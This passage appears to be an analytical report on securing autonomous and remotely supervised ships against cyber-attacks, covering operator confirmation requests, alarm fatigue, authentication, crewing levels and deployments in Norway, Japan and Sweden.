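Whether the vessel should act on an alert depends on what the action costs and how often alerts are real. Suppose slowing down for a few minutes costs $200, diverting to open water costs $5,000, and either would avoid an average of $1 million in damage if the attack were real. If one alert in 1,500 is real, acting on an alert avoids about $670 of damage on average, which justifies slowing down but not diverting. Even a poor detector can therefore be good enough to trigger a cheap precaution. If 40% of alerts are real, acting avoids an average of $400,000, and both actions are clearly worthwhile.

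### Approval, veto and notification

The vessel can wait for approval before acting, act unless somebody vetoes the action, or act first and then inform a person. The first two options give different results only when nobody answers in time, because otherwise the vessel does whatever the operator decides.

The table uses the better detector and the same operator, but assumes that the operator answers only 80% of requests in time.

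| | Acts only on approval | Acts unless vetoed | Acts, then informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the vessel acts on, out of 100 | 53 | 72 | 95 |
| Unnecessary actions in 10,000 voyages | 6 | 35 | 144 |
| Attacks it acts on, out of 100, if the attacker blocks every request | 0 | 95 | 95 |

If the vessel must wait for approval before it responds to a suspected intrusion, an attacker who can jam the link can stop it from responding at all. If the vessel acts unless a person vetoes the action, the same attacker can trigger an alert, block the veto and make the vessel carry out its default action. The default therefore has to be safe even when an attacker chooses the moment. Slowing down in open water is usually safe, but stopping in a traffic lane or heading for a fixed waiting point where boarders could be ready may not be.

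The number of unnecessary actions depends heavily on the detector's false-alarm rate. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, the last column would show 14.4 unnecessary actions per voyage, and the veto column about 3.5.

Asking for approval works well for a changed voyage plan, because a new route is rarely urgent and the vessel can normally follow the old one while it waits. IMO already calls for the master's approval of such changes. The request should show both routes on one chart, who submitted the change, and where the new route comes closer to land or leaves the usual traffic. If the old route has become dangerous, the vessel should slow down or hold off and keep asking, rather than follow the old route merely because nobody has approved a new one.

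An operator veto works well when the vessel loses a position source. If satellite positioning disappears, the vessel can switch to radar or dead reckoning immediately, since it has no satellite position left to use. It can then take larger steps, such as turning away from the coast, after a countdown unless the operator stops them. The length of the countdown depends on how quickly the estimated position becomes less accurate. With an unknown current of up to one knot and half a nautical mile of clear water on each side, the ship could be in danger after 30 minutes, so it should begin to turn well before then.

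If a collision is imminent, the vessel should act first and then inform the supervisor. In the ferry experiment, nobody who supervised three ferries without a warning took over within 20 seconds, so asking for confirmation at that stage would mostly waste time. But an attacker can fake the danger. INTERTANKO described a false AIS ship that could have drawn a tanker into Iranian waters. Before turning to avoid a target that appears only on AIS, the software should look for it on radar or camera. If it can't tell in time whether the target is real, slowing down is often safer than a large turn towards a shoal or a border.

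A veto with a very short countdown effectively just notifies the operator. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren argues that human control is "not just a symbolic emergency button" and depends on authority, awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene. An owner who gives an operator ten seconds to veto a manoeuvre shouldn't later blame the operator for allowing it.

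### What triggers a request

Before asking a person about an odd reading, the software can spend a minute or two on automatic checks, such as taking another radar range or depth reading, or comparing readings with a nearby ship in the same fleet. If the oddity disappears, a line in the log is enough. If it persists, or a second source also disagrees, the vessel slows down and sends a request to a person.

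Von Rechenberg, Rößler and colleagues, in *Guiding Ship Navigators through the Heavy Seas of Cyberattacks*, used a simple version of this. Their Cyber Incident Monitor watches the bridge network and warns the navigator about false messages. To allow for ordinary sensor noise, its check for implausible values reports an attack only after several anomalies within a set time. This reduces false alarms but delays detection slightly. In their simulations, the slowest detection by this check took 20 seconds, which would hardly matter on the open sea.

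Some alerts correctly report harmless events, such as a technician connecting a laptop to the engine network for planned maintenance. The company can register the laptop and the time of the visit beforehand so that the vessel doesn't ask for confirmation. The registration should expire when the visit ends, or an intruder could use the same laptop later.

### What the request should show

The operator needs to see which readings disagree, by how much and since when. A message such as "Radar range to the headland 1.7 nautical miles, satellite position implies 2.0" gives them something to check, which "Possible GPS attack, 87% confidence" does not. The request should also state what the vessel has already done, what it will do next, and when.

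The alerts in the Cyber Incident Monitor come close to this. Each one shows a priority, a short title, the time, the cause and the device that seems to have sent the false data. A checklist below the alert covers, in a fixed order, which information not to trust, how to check it and carry on safely, and how to restore the system. For a suspected attack on the position data, the navigator should stop trusting the GPS position everywhere except on the receiver's own display, take visual bearings if possible, and remove the suspicious device from the network.

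This advice suits the attack that the monitor detects, in which an intruder adds false messages to the bridge network but the receiver's own display remains correct. If a transmitter outside the ship is spoofing the signal, that display is also wrong, and a navigator who follows the first item on the checklist will read a false position. When the cause could be either attack, the request should recommend only checks that work for both, such as the visual bearing.

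Four nautical experts tried the display in a remote usability test because COVID-19 restrictions ruled out a larger in-person study. They thought aloud while using it and gave interviews afterwards, and the researchers changed the design in response. A test like this can reveal confusing labels and missing buttons, but this one didn't measure how often navigators respond correctly or what they do after repeated false alarms. Von Rechenberg and colleagues recommend a larger study that also measures workload.

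Too and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 14 students without maritime experience to watch a display of a ship's chart, controls and network traffic, and to click when they thought an attack was under way. After training, every student detected all five simulated attacks, in 3.6 seconds on average. Jamming took longest to detect, at 6.9 seconds, because the students had to notice that something had stopped. The nine students who had never taken a cybersecurity module did about as well as the five who had.

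However, the attacks were easy to see, because the spoofed position jumped to an inland airport and the ghost ships appeared in a large group. Students also knew to expect attacks, yet about 12% of their detections were false. On a real ship, a watchkeeper with the same display might see no attack for years, so nearly every attack they reported would be a false alarm. Before training, students often noticed that something was abnormal but couldn't explain it. A request should therefore suggest possible causes, but it shouldn't rely on the operator to choose between them.

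The researchers also showed the display to three maritime security specialists. One doubted that it would mean anything to an average, low-skilled sailor, and two thought the crew would need guidance on what to do next. The checklist in the Cyber Incident Monitor provides this guidance, so the two designs could complement each other.

Operators in the harbour trial described in *Foundation models on the bridge* preferred short phrases to dense text and wanted to see at all times who was in control. They disliked looking back and forth between the map and the camera, and asked for hazards, distances and the ship's path to be marked on the camera image. These labels would help with a fire or a diver in the water. When the suspected intrusion involves a false satellite position, the request should first show the camera image without labels, because labels placed using that position would be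 wrong too.

The vessel should ask the operator for a measurement, such as the bearing of a lighthouse or the range that a shore radar gives, and let the software compare it with the two candidate positions. This is better than asking "Is this an attack?", because most navigators would find that hard to answer, and "yes" and "no" are too easy to click. Measuring takes a minute or two longer, but an operator can't do it by reflex. The prompt should also include a "can't tell" button that keeps the precaution in place and brings in a second person.

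### Whom to ask, and over which channel

The first request should normally go to the operator responsible for the ship, who knows what it was doing. If that operator is busy, the control room needs a way to pass the request on. Under the Code, a station that shows alerts from several ships should be able to delegate the alerts from selected ships to another station, and an action taken at one station should be visible at the others. This prevents two operators from giving the same ship different answers.

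When the suspicion concerns the operator's account or control room, the vessel should ask someone else to confirm it. If a strange command came from an employee's login, asking for confirmation through the same login would let an intruder approve the command. The vessel could instead ask the master on a separate device, a backup centre, or somebody on board. For actions that could cause great harm, such as entering a port when the vessel's steering may be faulty, the owner could require two people to approve. But requiring a second approval makes a late response more likely, so this rule suits a changed voyage plan much better than an urgent manoeuvre.

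The vessel should send the request through a channel that avoids any system the attacker may control. If the suspected attack is a spoofed satellite signal, the normal data link is adequate, because the spoofer can't alter encrypted messages. If malware may be on the ship's network, the request should also go out through a small device with its own power, sensors and satellite connection. This device could send a few readings but probably no video. If the control room may be compromised, the company could use mobile phones with no connection to its computers.

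Sending the request over two channels at once protects against one of them failing. It also helps detect tampering, because if the two copies differ, somebody has probably altered one.

### How to authenticate the answer

The vessel must verify that the answer came from the right person and responds to the current request. Otherwise, an attacker could record a "position correct" answer on Monday and send it again on Tuesday. The vessel therefore puts a new random number in every request. The operator's security key, a small physical device, signs the answer together with this number, the vessel's name and an expiry time. The vessel rejects answers that are late, unsigned or meant for a different request.

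A physical key is better than a password because an intruder on the control room's computers can't copy it. But the intruder may be able to change what the operator sees, so that the operator signs an approval for something else. A key with its own small screen would help by showing the ship and the action before the operator presses the key's button.

The owner could also set different standards for different answers. An order to slow down might need only an ordinary login, while "ignore this alert and resume full speed" needs the key. This protects against the more dangerous mistake, dismissing a real intrusion, but makes it easier for an intruder to delay the ship, so the owner has to decide which risk is worse. A signature also can't show that the answer is right.

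### What the vessel does while it waits

The time an operator has to answer is the time until the ship reaches the nearest hazard, minus the time the ship needs to manoeuvre and a safety margin. At 12 knots, a ship reaches a shoal three nautical miles ahead in 15 minutes. If a turn takes three minutes and the owner wants a four-minute margin, the operator has eight minutes to answer. The captains whom Wróbel and colleagues questioned needed 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency, but at least one needed ten, so eight minutes would not be enough for everyone.

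When the ship's position is in doubt, the software has to use the shortest distance from any plausible position to a hazard, rather than measure from a single position on the chart. Slowing down gives the operator more time, but an unknown current keeps enlarging the area where the ship might be, so part of the extra time is lost.

*Foundation models on the bridge* tests a more flexible way to control the vessel during this time, using a vision-language model (software that interprets images and text together). After an alert, the system marks up to 15 short paths over open water on the forward camera image, and the model selects one of them or the option to hold position. The vessel then moves at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears. If the model takes too long, returns an error or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds position and notifies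 the control room.

The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real images. At least 11 people judged which actions were acceptable in each scene. The best model chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes, based on the majority of three attempts. Always holding position would have been acceptable in only 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%.

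These differences are uncertain because they come from 40 scenes, but they are a good reason not to assume that stopping is always safe. For example, it is better to move away from a burning boat than to stop beside it. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen paths took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute, whereas keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer.

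The model took about 16 seconds per attempt in this test. A slower setting took about 30 seconds in the live runs, where a person triggered the alert by hand. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably be faster and more accurate. More worryingly, models sometimes missed the hazard but still gave sensible-sounding advice, such as to slow down or keep clear. An operator who read only the advice might think the software had recognised the diver's flag.

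This system isn't designed to handle a false position. By default, the vessel holds position by steering back to a stored navigation position, so a spoofer could move it. A small vessel could instead use radar to hold its place relative to a quay or buoy. A large cargo ship usually can't hold position, so it would steer slowly by compass in deep water, or anchor if the depth and seabed are reliably known. IMO wants anchors that the ship or a remote operator can activate in a fallback state, which makes anchoring feasible without a crew.

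Depending on the risk assessment, the Code also calls for more than one independent fallback state. This is especially useful against attacks. If the satellite position is suspect, the software should choose a fallback that doesn't use it.

### Alarm fatigue and attacks on attention

A confirmation request arrives among many other alarms. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships and concluded that most alarms had little operational value. The data covered about 2,000 days of operation, according to The Maritime Executive (2026). Fewer than half of the ships met the target of 30 alarms an hour used by onshore industries. The hourly number of bridge alarms in the open sea has nearly tripled in almost two decades, according to figures in Marine Link's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established*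 (2024).

According to DCN's *Alarming report reveals seafarer exhaustion*, cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, or about one every 33 seconds, and a peak of 4,691 in ten minutes. Both numbers can be right only if the first is an average or counts something different. A detector with 1.4 false alarms a day would add almost nothing to this load, but the crew could easily miss its alerts among the others.

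Crews silence alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypass the circuits. On ships whose engine rooms run unattended, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. Such an engine room is probably the closest existing parallel to a vessel that calls a person when it needs help, which suggests the calls will soon become a nuisance unless the owner limits them.

An attacker can deliberately exploit a vessel's requests for confirmation. *Keeping the human element to secure autonomous shipping operations* (Meland, Nesheim and Rødseth, 2023) examines planned autonomous operations on European waterways. It recommends that designers build in ways to involve people, so that somebody understands the situation and can take control, but it also warns that attackers may aim to exhaust remote operators.

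Such an attack can be simple. If each request takes three minutes to check, 20 requests an hour take up all of one operator's time. An attacker could trigger them by faking ships on AIS, jamming signals in short bursts, or sending small boats that approach and turn away. After an hour, the operator may be rejecting requests after only a glance, and the attacker can then start the real attack.

A vessel that responds to an alert before asking a person to confirm it is still partly exposed, because each false alarm delays the ship. Meland and colleagues estimated that the most likely attackers are those who want to deny service or cause harm. They note that criminals often stop a business from operating and demand a ransom. A fleet that slows down at every alert is a good target for such attackers.

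*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021) mathematically models a defence in which the system highlights only one in every two, three or more alerts, so that the operator has time to examine it. The system shows the others silently or in a pale colour. Colleagues can handle them, or the same operator can look at them later if they aren't urgent. The model assumes that people notice only highlighted alerts, so its results depend on how well that assumption fits a real control room.

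Skipping alerts at fixed intervals seems risky for ships, since the system may make the real attack less noticeable. Combining alerts that probably share a cause would be better. If five ships in one bay lose their satellite positions within a minute, the operator should get one request about the bay. The software can delay a request about a suspicious login on a moored ship while another ship is heading for a shoal. A sudden increase in requests should bring in a second operator, because either the detector has failed or somebody is trying to distract the first operator.

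Limits on the number of confirmation requests should never stop a vessel from taking precautions. For example, if the fifth alert in an hour goes into a queue, the ship that raised it should still slow down.

### One request from start to finish

A small uncrewed container ship is travelling north at 12 knots, with the coast to the west and open water to the east. An operator ashore is supervising it and two other ships. At 01:50 a spoofer begins to shift the ship's satellite position reading, and the autopilot gradually steers the ship towards the coast.

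By 02:10 the ship is 600 metres west of its track. Radar puts a headland directly to the west at 1.7 nautical miles, but the satellite position implies 2.0. The echo sounder shows 22 metres where the chart and tide predict 35. Because two unrelated checks have failed, the ship slows to 6 knots and sends this request over its data link and a separate satellite device:

> The ship's position has been doubtful since about 01:50. The radar range to the headland is 1.7 miles; the expected range is 2.0. The depth is 22 metres; the expected depth is 35. Speed is now 6 knots. There may be a shoal 3 miles ahead. The ship will turn east at 02:20 unless you confirm the satellite position. Get a radar range and bearing from the shore station and enter them here.

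The camera is little help because the ship has moved straight towards the headland, so the headland's direction hasn't changed. The operator telephones the vessel traffic service, asks specifically for a radar measurement, and enters it at 02:14. The measurement matches the ship's own radar. The operator signs the answer with the security key, and the ship stops using the satellite position and continues by radar and compass. The operator steers it back to the track and meanwhile asks the traffic service to warn nearby ships that its AIS position is wrong. The delay is a few minutes.

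In the second version, the operator gives a wrong answer. They look at a public tracking website, see the ship on its planned track, and try to confirm the satellite position. The form has a field for the source of the measurement, and the software rejects a position from AIS. The operator then calls the traffic service, but someone there reads out the AIS position instead of the radar measurement. The operator enters it as a radar fix and signs it.

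The ship now has an answer that is valid and well-sourced but wrong. It should cancel the turn because the operator vetoed it, but it shouldn't return to full speed while its own radar and depth readings still disagree with the chart. It should send the evidence to a second operator without the first operator's conclusion, so that the second checks it independently. Whatever either operator answers, the ship should turn east if the depth falls below 15 metres, and then inform them both.

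This limit could come too late, because an echo sounder measures the depth under the ship and may give no warning of a steep rock. The first operator could also override the turn. The Code rightly calls for an override that works immediately, so an operator who trusts a false position can still run the ship aground.

In the third version, nobody answers. The operator may be busy with another ship, or the attacker may be jamming the link. At 02:15 the ship also sends the request to a second operator and the master. At 02:20 the shoal is still about two nautical miles ahead, and the ship turns east. It steers by gyrocompass, checks the heading against the magnetic compass, and uses radar to detect traffic. Once in deep water, it stays there at low speed and keeps repeating the request.

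Suppose the operator finally answers at 02:31 and finds that the satellite position was correct. The radar software had matched the wrong headland, and the depth mismatch came from an old chart. The ship has lost roughly half an hour. This could happen about once in two years of continuous sailing if there is one false alarm per million checks, or every day if there is one per thousand.

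## Is a vessel more secure with people on board, supervised from shore, or left to itself?

A vessel with a full crew is probably more secure against false data and a lost link than one supervised only from shore, and a vessel that nobody is watching is usually the least secure. Boarding is a partial exception, because attackers have nobody to take hostage on an uncrewed ship. A vessel with a small crew and support from shore could be more secure than one with a full crew alone, but only if the people ashore have information the crew lack and the crew can disconnect the shore centre when an intruder takes it over.

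This ranking is tentative, because no published experiment seems to have tested the same attack under all four arrangements. The table gives a judgement for each arrangement and shows whether it rests on an experiment, a real incident or only an argument. A small crew here means at least one person on board who can take control, with some of the usual work done ashore. Without real-time supervision, the software sails the ship and people check the logs later.

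| Threat | Full crew | Small crew with shore support | No crew, remote supervision | No real-time supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False position | Fairly good near land, if officers check radar or landmarks (experiment) | Better than a crew alone, if the shore has independent data (argument) | Probably worse than a crew, unless shore radar covers the area (argument) | Poor, because software can miss a slow drift (experiment) |
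| Falsified displays | Poor for a lone officer when the displays agree (experiment) | Better, if some data reach shore by a separate route (argument) | Poor, because the same false data reach shore (argument) | Poor, unless a separate sensor disagrees (argument) |
| Lost link | Good, because the crew keep sailing (incident) | Good, but the crew lose expert help (argument) | Depends on the fallback state; short losses may do little harm (incident) | Fairly good, because the vessel doesn't rely on the link (argument) |
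| Compromised remote operations centre (ROC) | Good, if no centre can control the ship (argument) | Fairly good, if the crew notice and can disconnect it (argument) | Poor, and other ships may be at risk too (argument) | Poor, if the centre can send routes or software updates (argument) |
| Insider | Mixed: a crew member can plant malware, but colleagues may notice (incident) | Mixed: fewer colleagues on board, more people ashore with access (argument) | Mixed: no insider at sea, but one ashore may reach several ships (argument) | Mixed: suppliers and repair staff still have access (argument) |
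| Boarding | Mixed: the crew can raise the alarm and resist, but may become hostages (incident) | Fewer people to resist, and hostages are still possible (argument) | No hostages, but nobody to resist (incident) | No hostages, but the owner may find out late (argument) |

Only eight of the 24 judgements rest on an experiment or incident, and that evidence is weaker than the labels suggest. The lone officers who trusted their displays faced a compass fault, not an attack. The software that missed a slow drift used recordings from one yacht. The "good" rating for a crew without a link rests on the incident involving the tanker *VL Prosperity*, whose loss of communications is not well established. Incidents also show only that something can happen, not how often it does.

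Losing the link to shore is the one threat that an unattended vessel may handle better than a remotely supervised one. Jamming the link does little to a vessel designed to sail without contact, but it lets an attacker choose when a supervised vessel loses its operator. The rest of the time, the unattended vessel is worse off because nobody is there to correct it.

### Frameworks that compare levels of autonomy

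*SAFE-MASS Sociotechnical Array Framework for Evolving Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Praestegaard Larsen, Rauffet and Espes, presents a more detailed risk grid. It combines four levels of autonomy with eight dimensions, including the ship's computer systems, location, human factors, vessel functions and regulation. The levels come from IMO's earlier review of its treaties and are automated decision support, remote control with a crew on board, remote control without a crew, and full autonomy. Each cell pairs a weakness with possible safeguards, such as encryption, training or an incident plan.

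Praestegaard Larsen and colleagues' view of the levels is close to the one in the table. Remote control adds communication channels that attackers can target, and removing the crew makes immediate human intervention impossible. Their framework can help an owner find gaps in a security plan, for example if the plan covers encryption thoroughly but leaves out the operator's workload. But they built it from a literature review, so it can't supply success rates that nobody has measured.

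Symes, Blanco-Davis and colleagues (2024) find in *The survivability of autonomous vessels from cyber-attacks* that automated vessels are highly susceptible to cyber-attacks and have a low ability to recover. They found so little on attacks against autonomous ships that they widened their search to the whole maritime sector, assuming attackers would use similar methods. Much of their evidence therefore concerns conventionally staffed organisations and ships. It is a good reason to worry about ships' computers, but it doesn't show that removing the crew makes an attack more likely to succeed.

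### Why a second watcher may add little

A remote operator adds less protection to a crewed vessel if the operator and the crew tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the crew miss 30% of attacks and the remote operator misses 40%. If either of them can raise the alarm, an attack goes unnoticed only when both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(crew miss) × P(operator misses, given that the crew missed)

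If the crew's and the remote operator's errors are independent, the operator misses 40% of the attacks that the crew misses, so both miss 0.30 × 0.40, or 12% of all attacks. But if the operator's screen repeats the false position on the bridge display, every attack that fools the crew may fool the operator too. Both would then miss 30% of attacks, and the operator would detect none that the crew had missed.

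Errors can also overlap when the crew and the operator never speak to each other, because some attacks are hard for everyone to detect. For example, if three quarters of attacks are crude and one quarter are subtle, the crew might miss 10% of the crude attacks and 90% of the subtle ones, while the operator misses 20% and 100%. Their overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%. Both miss 2% of crude attacks and 90% of subtle ones, which is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.90, or 24% of all attacks. That is twice the 12% expected if their errors were independent, because the crew would have caught most of the attacks that the operator catches.

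What the second watcher can see therefore matters more to an owner than how good that watcher is. If the crew misses 30% of attacks, a second watcher who misses half of all attacks for unrelated reasons would reduce the share that goes unnoticed to 15%, while one who misses only the same 30% as the crew would not reduce it at all. For detecting a false satellite position, a mediocre operator with access to shore radar may be more useful than an excellent one with a copy of the bridge display.

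Two people may also each pay less attention because the other is watching. If the crew's miss rate rises to 45% and the operator's to 55%, they will both miss the same problem about 25% of the time, even if their errors are independent. All of these figures are invented, and it isn't clear how large this effect is on ships.

The calculation also holds only if one person's suspicion is enough to trigger a response. If the company acts only when both people agree, it responds to 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, of attacks, which is fewer than with either person alone. The effect is much the same if the master dismisses a worried call from shore.

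### Who is still on board

Operators trying to remove crews from cargo ships have mostly moved jobs off the ship one at a time. The fertiliser company Yara ordered the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* in 2017. Nearly a year and a half after the ship entered service, its project manager hoped it would sail without a crew within two years, or by around 2025, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. In February 2026, Workboat365 still described bridge teams aboard the ship and aboard *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric vessels owned by the Norwegian grocery company ASKO.

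The three vessels began with five or six people each and later sailed with three, the shipping magazine Skipsrevyen reports. Then the chief engineer moved ashore. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, a mid-2026 account by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes one chief engineer overseeing all three vessels from a remote operations centre. *Marit* had two people aboard, who could take control if necessary, while it awaited final approval to cross the Oslofjord without them. The companies want to move the navigator ashore next, and then the captain.

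Even the first step took longer than planned. The supplier Kongsberg expected full approval in 2024 for moving the engineer, after a test period under the class society DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Approval for one vessel came in July 2025.

Pål André Eriksen, a senior vice president at Kongsberg Maritime, points out that a chief engineer already spends much of the job monitoring automated systems, which makes the role a natural one to move ashore. The navigator, who can look out of the window, stays on board longer, but moving the engineer first weakens security because the ship loses the person best able to run the machinery by hand.

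Reach Subsea, a Norwegian survey company, has gone further with a smaller vessel. *Reach Remote 1* is 24 metres long, has nobody on board and inspects pipelines and other equipment on the seabed. Until late 2025, a support vessel had to accompany it. Reach Subsea (2025) announced a permit from the Norwegian Maritime Authority to operate without one, and in February 2026 it reported full flag-state approval for commercial work in European waters (Reach Subsea, 2026). The sister vessel in Australia has completed a 26-day remote operation, according to Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the design.

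The Norwegian authority asked for extensive reporting and risk assessments before it allowed the support vessel to operate. Bjørg Mathisen Døving, who runs the programme, says in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) that the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency applied a similar test and found a level of safety at least equivalent to what international rules require, according to AGCC, the Aberdeen chamber of commerce. Australia's survey certificate covers the remote operations centre as well as the vessel, according to Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters*.

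Requiring an autonomous vessel to be as safe as a crewed one is a sensible test for stability or fire protection, where crewed ships must meet a known standard. The test is much harder to apply to intrusions, because nobody has established what share of attacks a crew would notice. A regulator can confirm that a company has procedures and backups, but without that figure it can't tell whether an autonomous vessel detects attacks as well as a crewed one.

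Japan has the most ambitious programme for larger ships, but descriptions of it conflict on whether the ships carry crew. The programme, MEGURI2040, is funded by the Nippon Foundation and has four vessels with government approval: the passenger ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*, the container ships *Genbu* and *Mikage*, and the cargo ship *Hokuren Maru No. 2*. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes "fully crewless operations". But the transport ministry's notice of the ferry's approval, *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (MLIT, 2025), states that for now seafarers are always on board autonomous ships, where they handle radio calls and watch for the lights and shapes that other vessels display.

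The ministry's description is more convincing, because other accounts of the ships mention crews. Riviera, a maritime news publisher, reports that *Genbu* navigates itself from berth to berth while its crew monitor it and can take control. The ship has eight or nine people on board. The inspections approved the automated system but did not approve operating the ship without people on board. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, a report on the programme, says that fully autonomous ships will also need new legislation.

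Sweden has tried the same gradual approach with passengers. The ferry *Estelle* began service in Stockholm in 2023. The ferry company Torghatten planned to start with an operator on board and eventually monitor the ferry from shore. The Swedish Transport Agency was responsible for final approval of the ferry's autonomous technology, according to Offshore Energy. RISE, a Swedish research institute, now coordinates a project on how such ferries and their control centres should prepare for emergencies. Preparing for emergencies is harder on a ferry than on an empty survey vessel, because somebody has to help the passengers when the automation fails.

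Security doesn't seem to have driven any of these decisions. SINTEF gives cost, emissions and a shortage of qualified seafarers as the reasons for moving crews ashore. The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) cites an ageing workforce, the need to supply about 400 inhabited islands, and accidents caused by human error. It mentions cyber disruption, but as an unsettled question of liability. The ministry's own follow-up concerns crew workload. MLIT's *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026) scheduled an interim report on this for August 2026.

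These deployments are therefore good evidence that regulators will allow smaller crews and, for small vessels, none. They provide little evidence of how well the vessels resist attacks, because a year without trouble on a short fjord crossing could just mean that no careful spoofer targeted the ship.

### What happens when a small crew has two emergencies

A fire drill on *Genbu* is a rare measurement of what a smaller crew can do. The ship's managers expect to reduce its crew to six, and in October 2025 six people practised for an engine-room fire while the ship was alongside a quay (Sakurai, 2026, *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing*). They had to find the fire, close the dampers that let in air, account for everybody and release carbon dioxide to smother the flames. The roll call matters because the gas can kill anyone still in the room.

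The target was ten minutes. The six finished in 7 minutes 27 seconds the first time and 7 minutes 28 seconds the second, even though they had tightened the checks in between. In a third run, with the first engineer injured and out of contact, they took 11 minutes 32 seconds, and the log contains no roll call or order to release the gas. The others had to search for the engineer, cover the engineer's job and fight the fire at once, and the chain of command became confused.

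Three runs by one crew in port are not much evidence, and no team of eight or nine did the same drill for comparison. Sakurai warns against applying the results to other conditions. Still, the same pattern is plausible in a cyber-attack. A crew of six that can handle a fire, or steer by hand after losing the bridge controls, may not be able to do both at once. An attacker could exploit this by waiting for an emergency, or causing one, before attacking.

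The same drill also supports having nobody aboard. In the first run, it took six minutes to reach the roll call, and the order to release the gas came five seconds after it. An empty engine room would need no roll call, so with motor-driven dampers, a remote operator could release the gas almost as soon as a person or a system confirmed the fire. Sakurai notes that a fully uncrewed ship may need extra equipment of this kind. It would also need protection against false fire signals, or an intruder could use the gas system to stop the engine.

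Some of the hardest situations may therefore arise on ships with very few people, who need protecting but can't do everything the designers expected of them.

### The case for taking people off

The most common safety argument for automation is that people cause most accidents, so removing them should make vessels safer. The Nippon Foundation attributes about 80% of maritime accidents to human error, and Praestegaard Larsen and colleagues cite estimates of 80% to 90%.

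These figures support a weaker conclusion, because people do nearly all the navigating at present, so nearly any accident will involve some human error. The figures also leave out the accidents that people prevented. The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* could count as human error, since the crew overlooked several warnings, but the antenna cable would still have come loose without a crew. Automation would have helped if its designers had given it a better way to detect the problem; otherwise it would have followed the same false position onto the shoal.

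Crew safety is a stronger argument for taking people off the ship. People who work ashore can't drown if it sinks, and boarders can't hold them captive for 14 months, as the Houthis held the crew of the *Galaxy Leader*. This benefit is certain on every voyage, whereas harm from a missed attack is only possible. But a large ship without a crew can still hit a ferry, so removing the crew may make the owner's employees safer while putting other people in more danger.

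Some seafarers support the technology. Mitsuharu Matsuura, president of the All Japan Seamen's Union, welcomed the four Japanese vessels in The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). He expected lighter workloads and safer workplaces, and hoped a new generation would take over as crew. This is support for automation that helps crews, which is different from support for ships without them.

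Labour shortages are a more practical reason to move work ashore. Kongsberg's Ryste told the trade publication Ship Technology that the company has trouble finding qualified seafarers, and that jobs on land are important for attracting people. Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF says a wheelchair user may be unable to work on a ship but could work on a bridge ashore. A well-staffed shore centre may protect a vessel better than tired officers on a ship with unfilled posts.

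### Who pays for the savings

For a cargo ship, the financial case depends on one shore crew watching several ships. SINTEF reports that *Reach Remote 1* needs 75% fewer crew and emits 90% less than the large offshore ships it replaces, largely because it is much smaller. A cargo ship can't shrink similarly because it has to carry cargo. SINTEF's Nordahl therefore wants ships to become more independent, so that the same people can oversee more of them.

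An invented example shows how strong the incentive is to have one operator watch several ships. Suppose a small coastal ship needs two officers aboard to keep a round-the-clock watch, and two more to relieve them during their leave. At $100,000 each, they cost $400,000 a year. Staffing one desk ashore around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,750 of them. At the same rate, they cost $500,000, which is more than the officers if the desk covers only one ship. If the operator on duty watches three ships, the cost per ship falls to about $167,000, and the owner saves about $233,000 on each.

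Keeping a security analyst on duty at all hours would cost another $500,000. Spread over three ships, this would use up $167,000 of the $233,000 for each ship. Spread over ten, it would cost only $50,000 per ship. A small company therefore has good reason to leave out the analyst, even though having one is among the main advantages of a shore centre. A large company can afford an analyst but could lose more ships in a single break-in.

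If losing the ship would cost $20 million, a saving of $233,000 a year would offset an increase of about 1.2 percentage points in the annual risk of losing it. It's unclear whether removing the officers would increase the risk by more or less than that. This calculation also leaves out the lives of the crew and the harm to other people, so it can suggest what the owner might choose but not what a regulator should allow.

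The same savings affect what operators see. In the fleet system that SINTEF describes, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and switches their screens to a detailed view. This is sensible for breakdowns, but an attack that the software misses would not trigger the detailed view. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. Spoofing over a wide area would affect several ships at once, so the company needs that second crew on duty, and paying them reduces the savings.

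### Distance from help

The best argument for keeping a crew on board is recovery, and it gets stronger the farther a ship is from shore. Symes and colleagues rate automated vessels poorly on recovery, and Kenney and Macdonald want crews to have the final say on safe navigation. Crews can keep a ship safe until specialists arrive, as on the *VL Prosperity*, which answers the usual objection that they can't do much about malware.

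The Norwegian cargo ships are good candidates for smaller crews partly because they don't go far. According to Kongsberg, engineers travel from the control centre in Horten to fix problems on board. If an attack disables one of these ships in the fjord, tugs and technicians may be nearby, but the ship is also close to rocks.

*Reach Remote 1* can be hundreds of kilometres offshore. Seagulls nested on its satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection, which somebody on board could easily have fixed by clearing the nests. Kongsberg Maritime calls this a minor challenge, and nothing suggests that it caused any harm. But a small vessel in open water has little nearby to hit and no cargo to spill, so its record doesn't show that removing a tanker's crew would be safe.

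### The ways in that remote access adds

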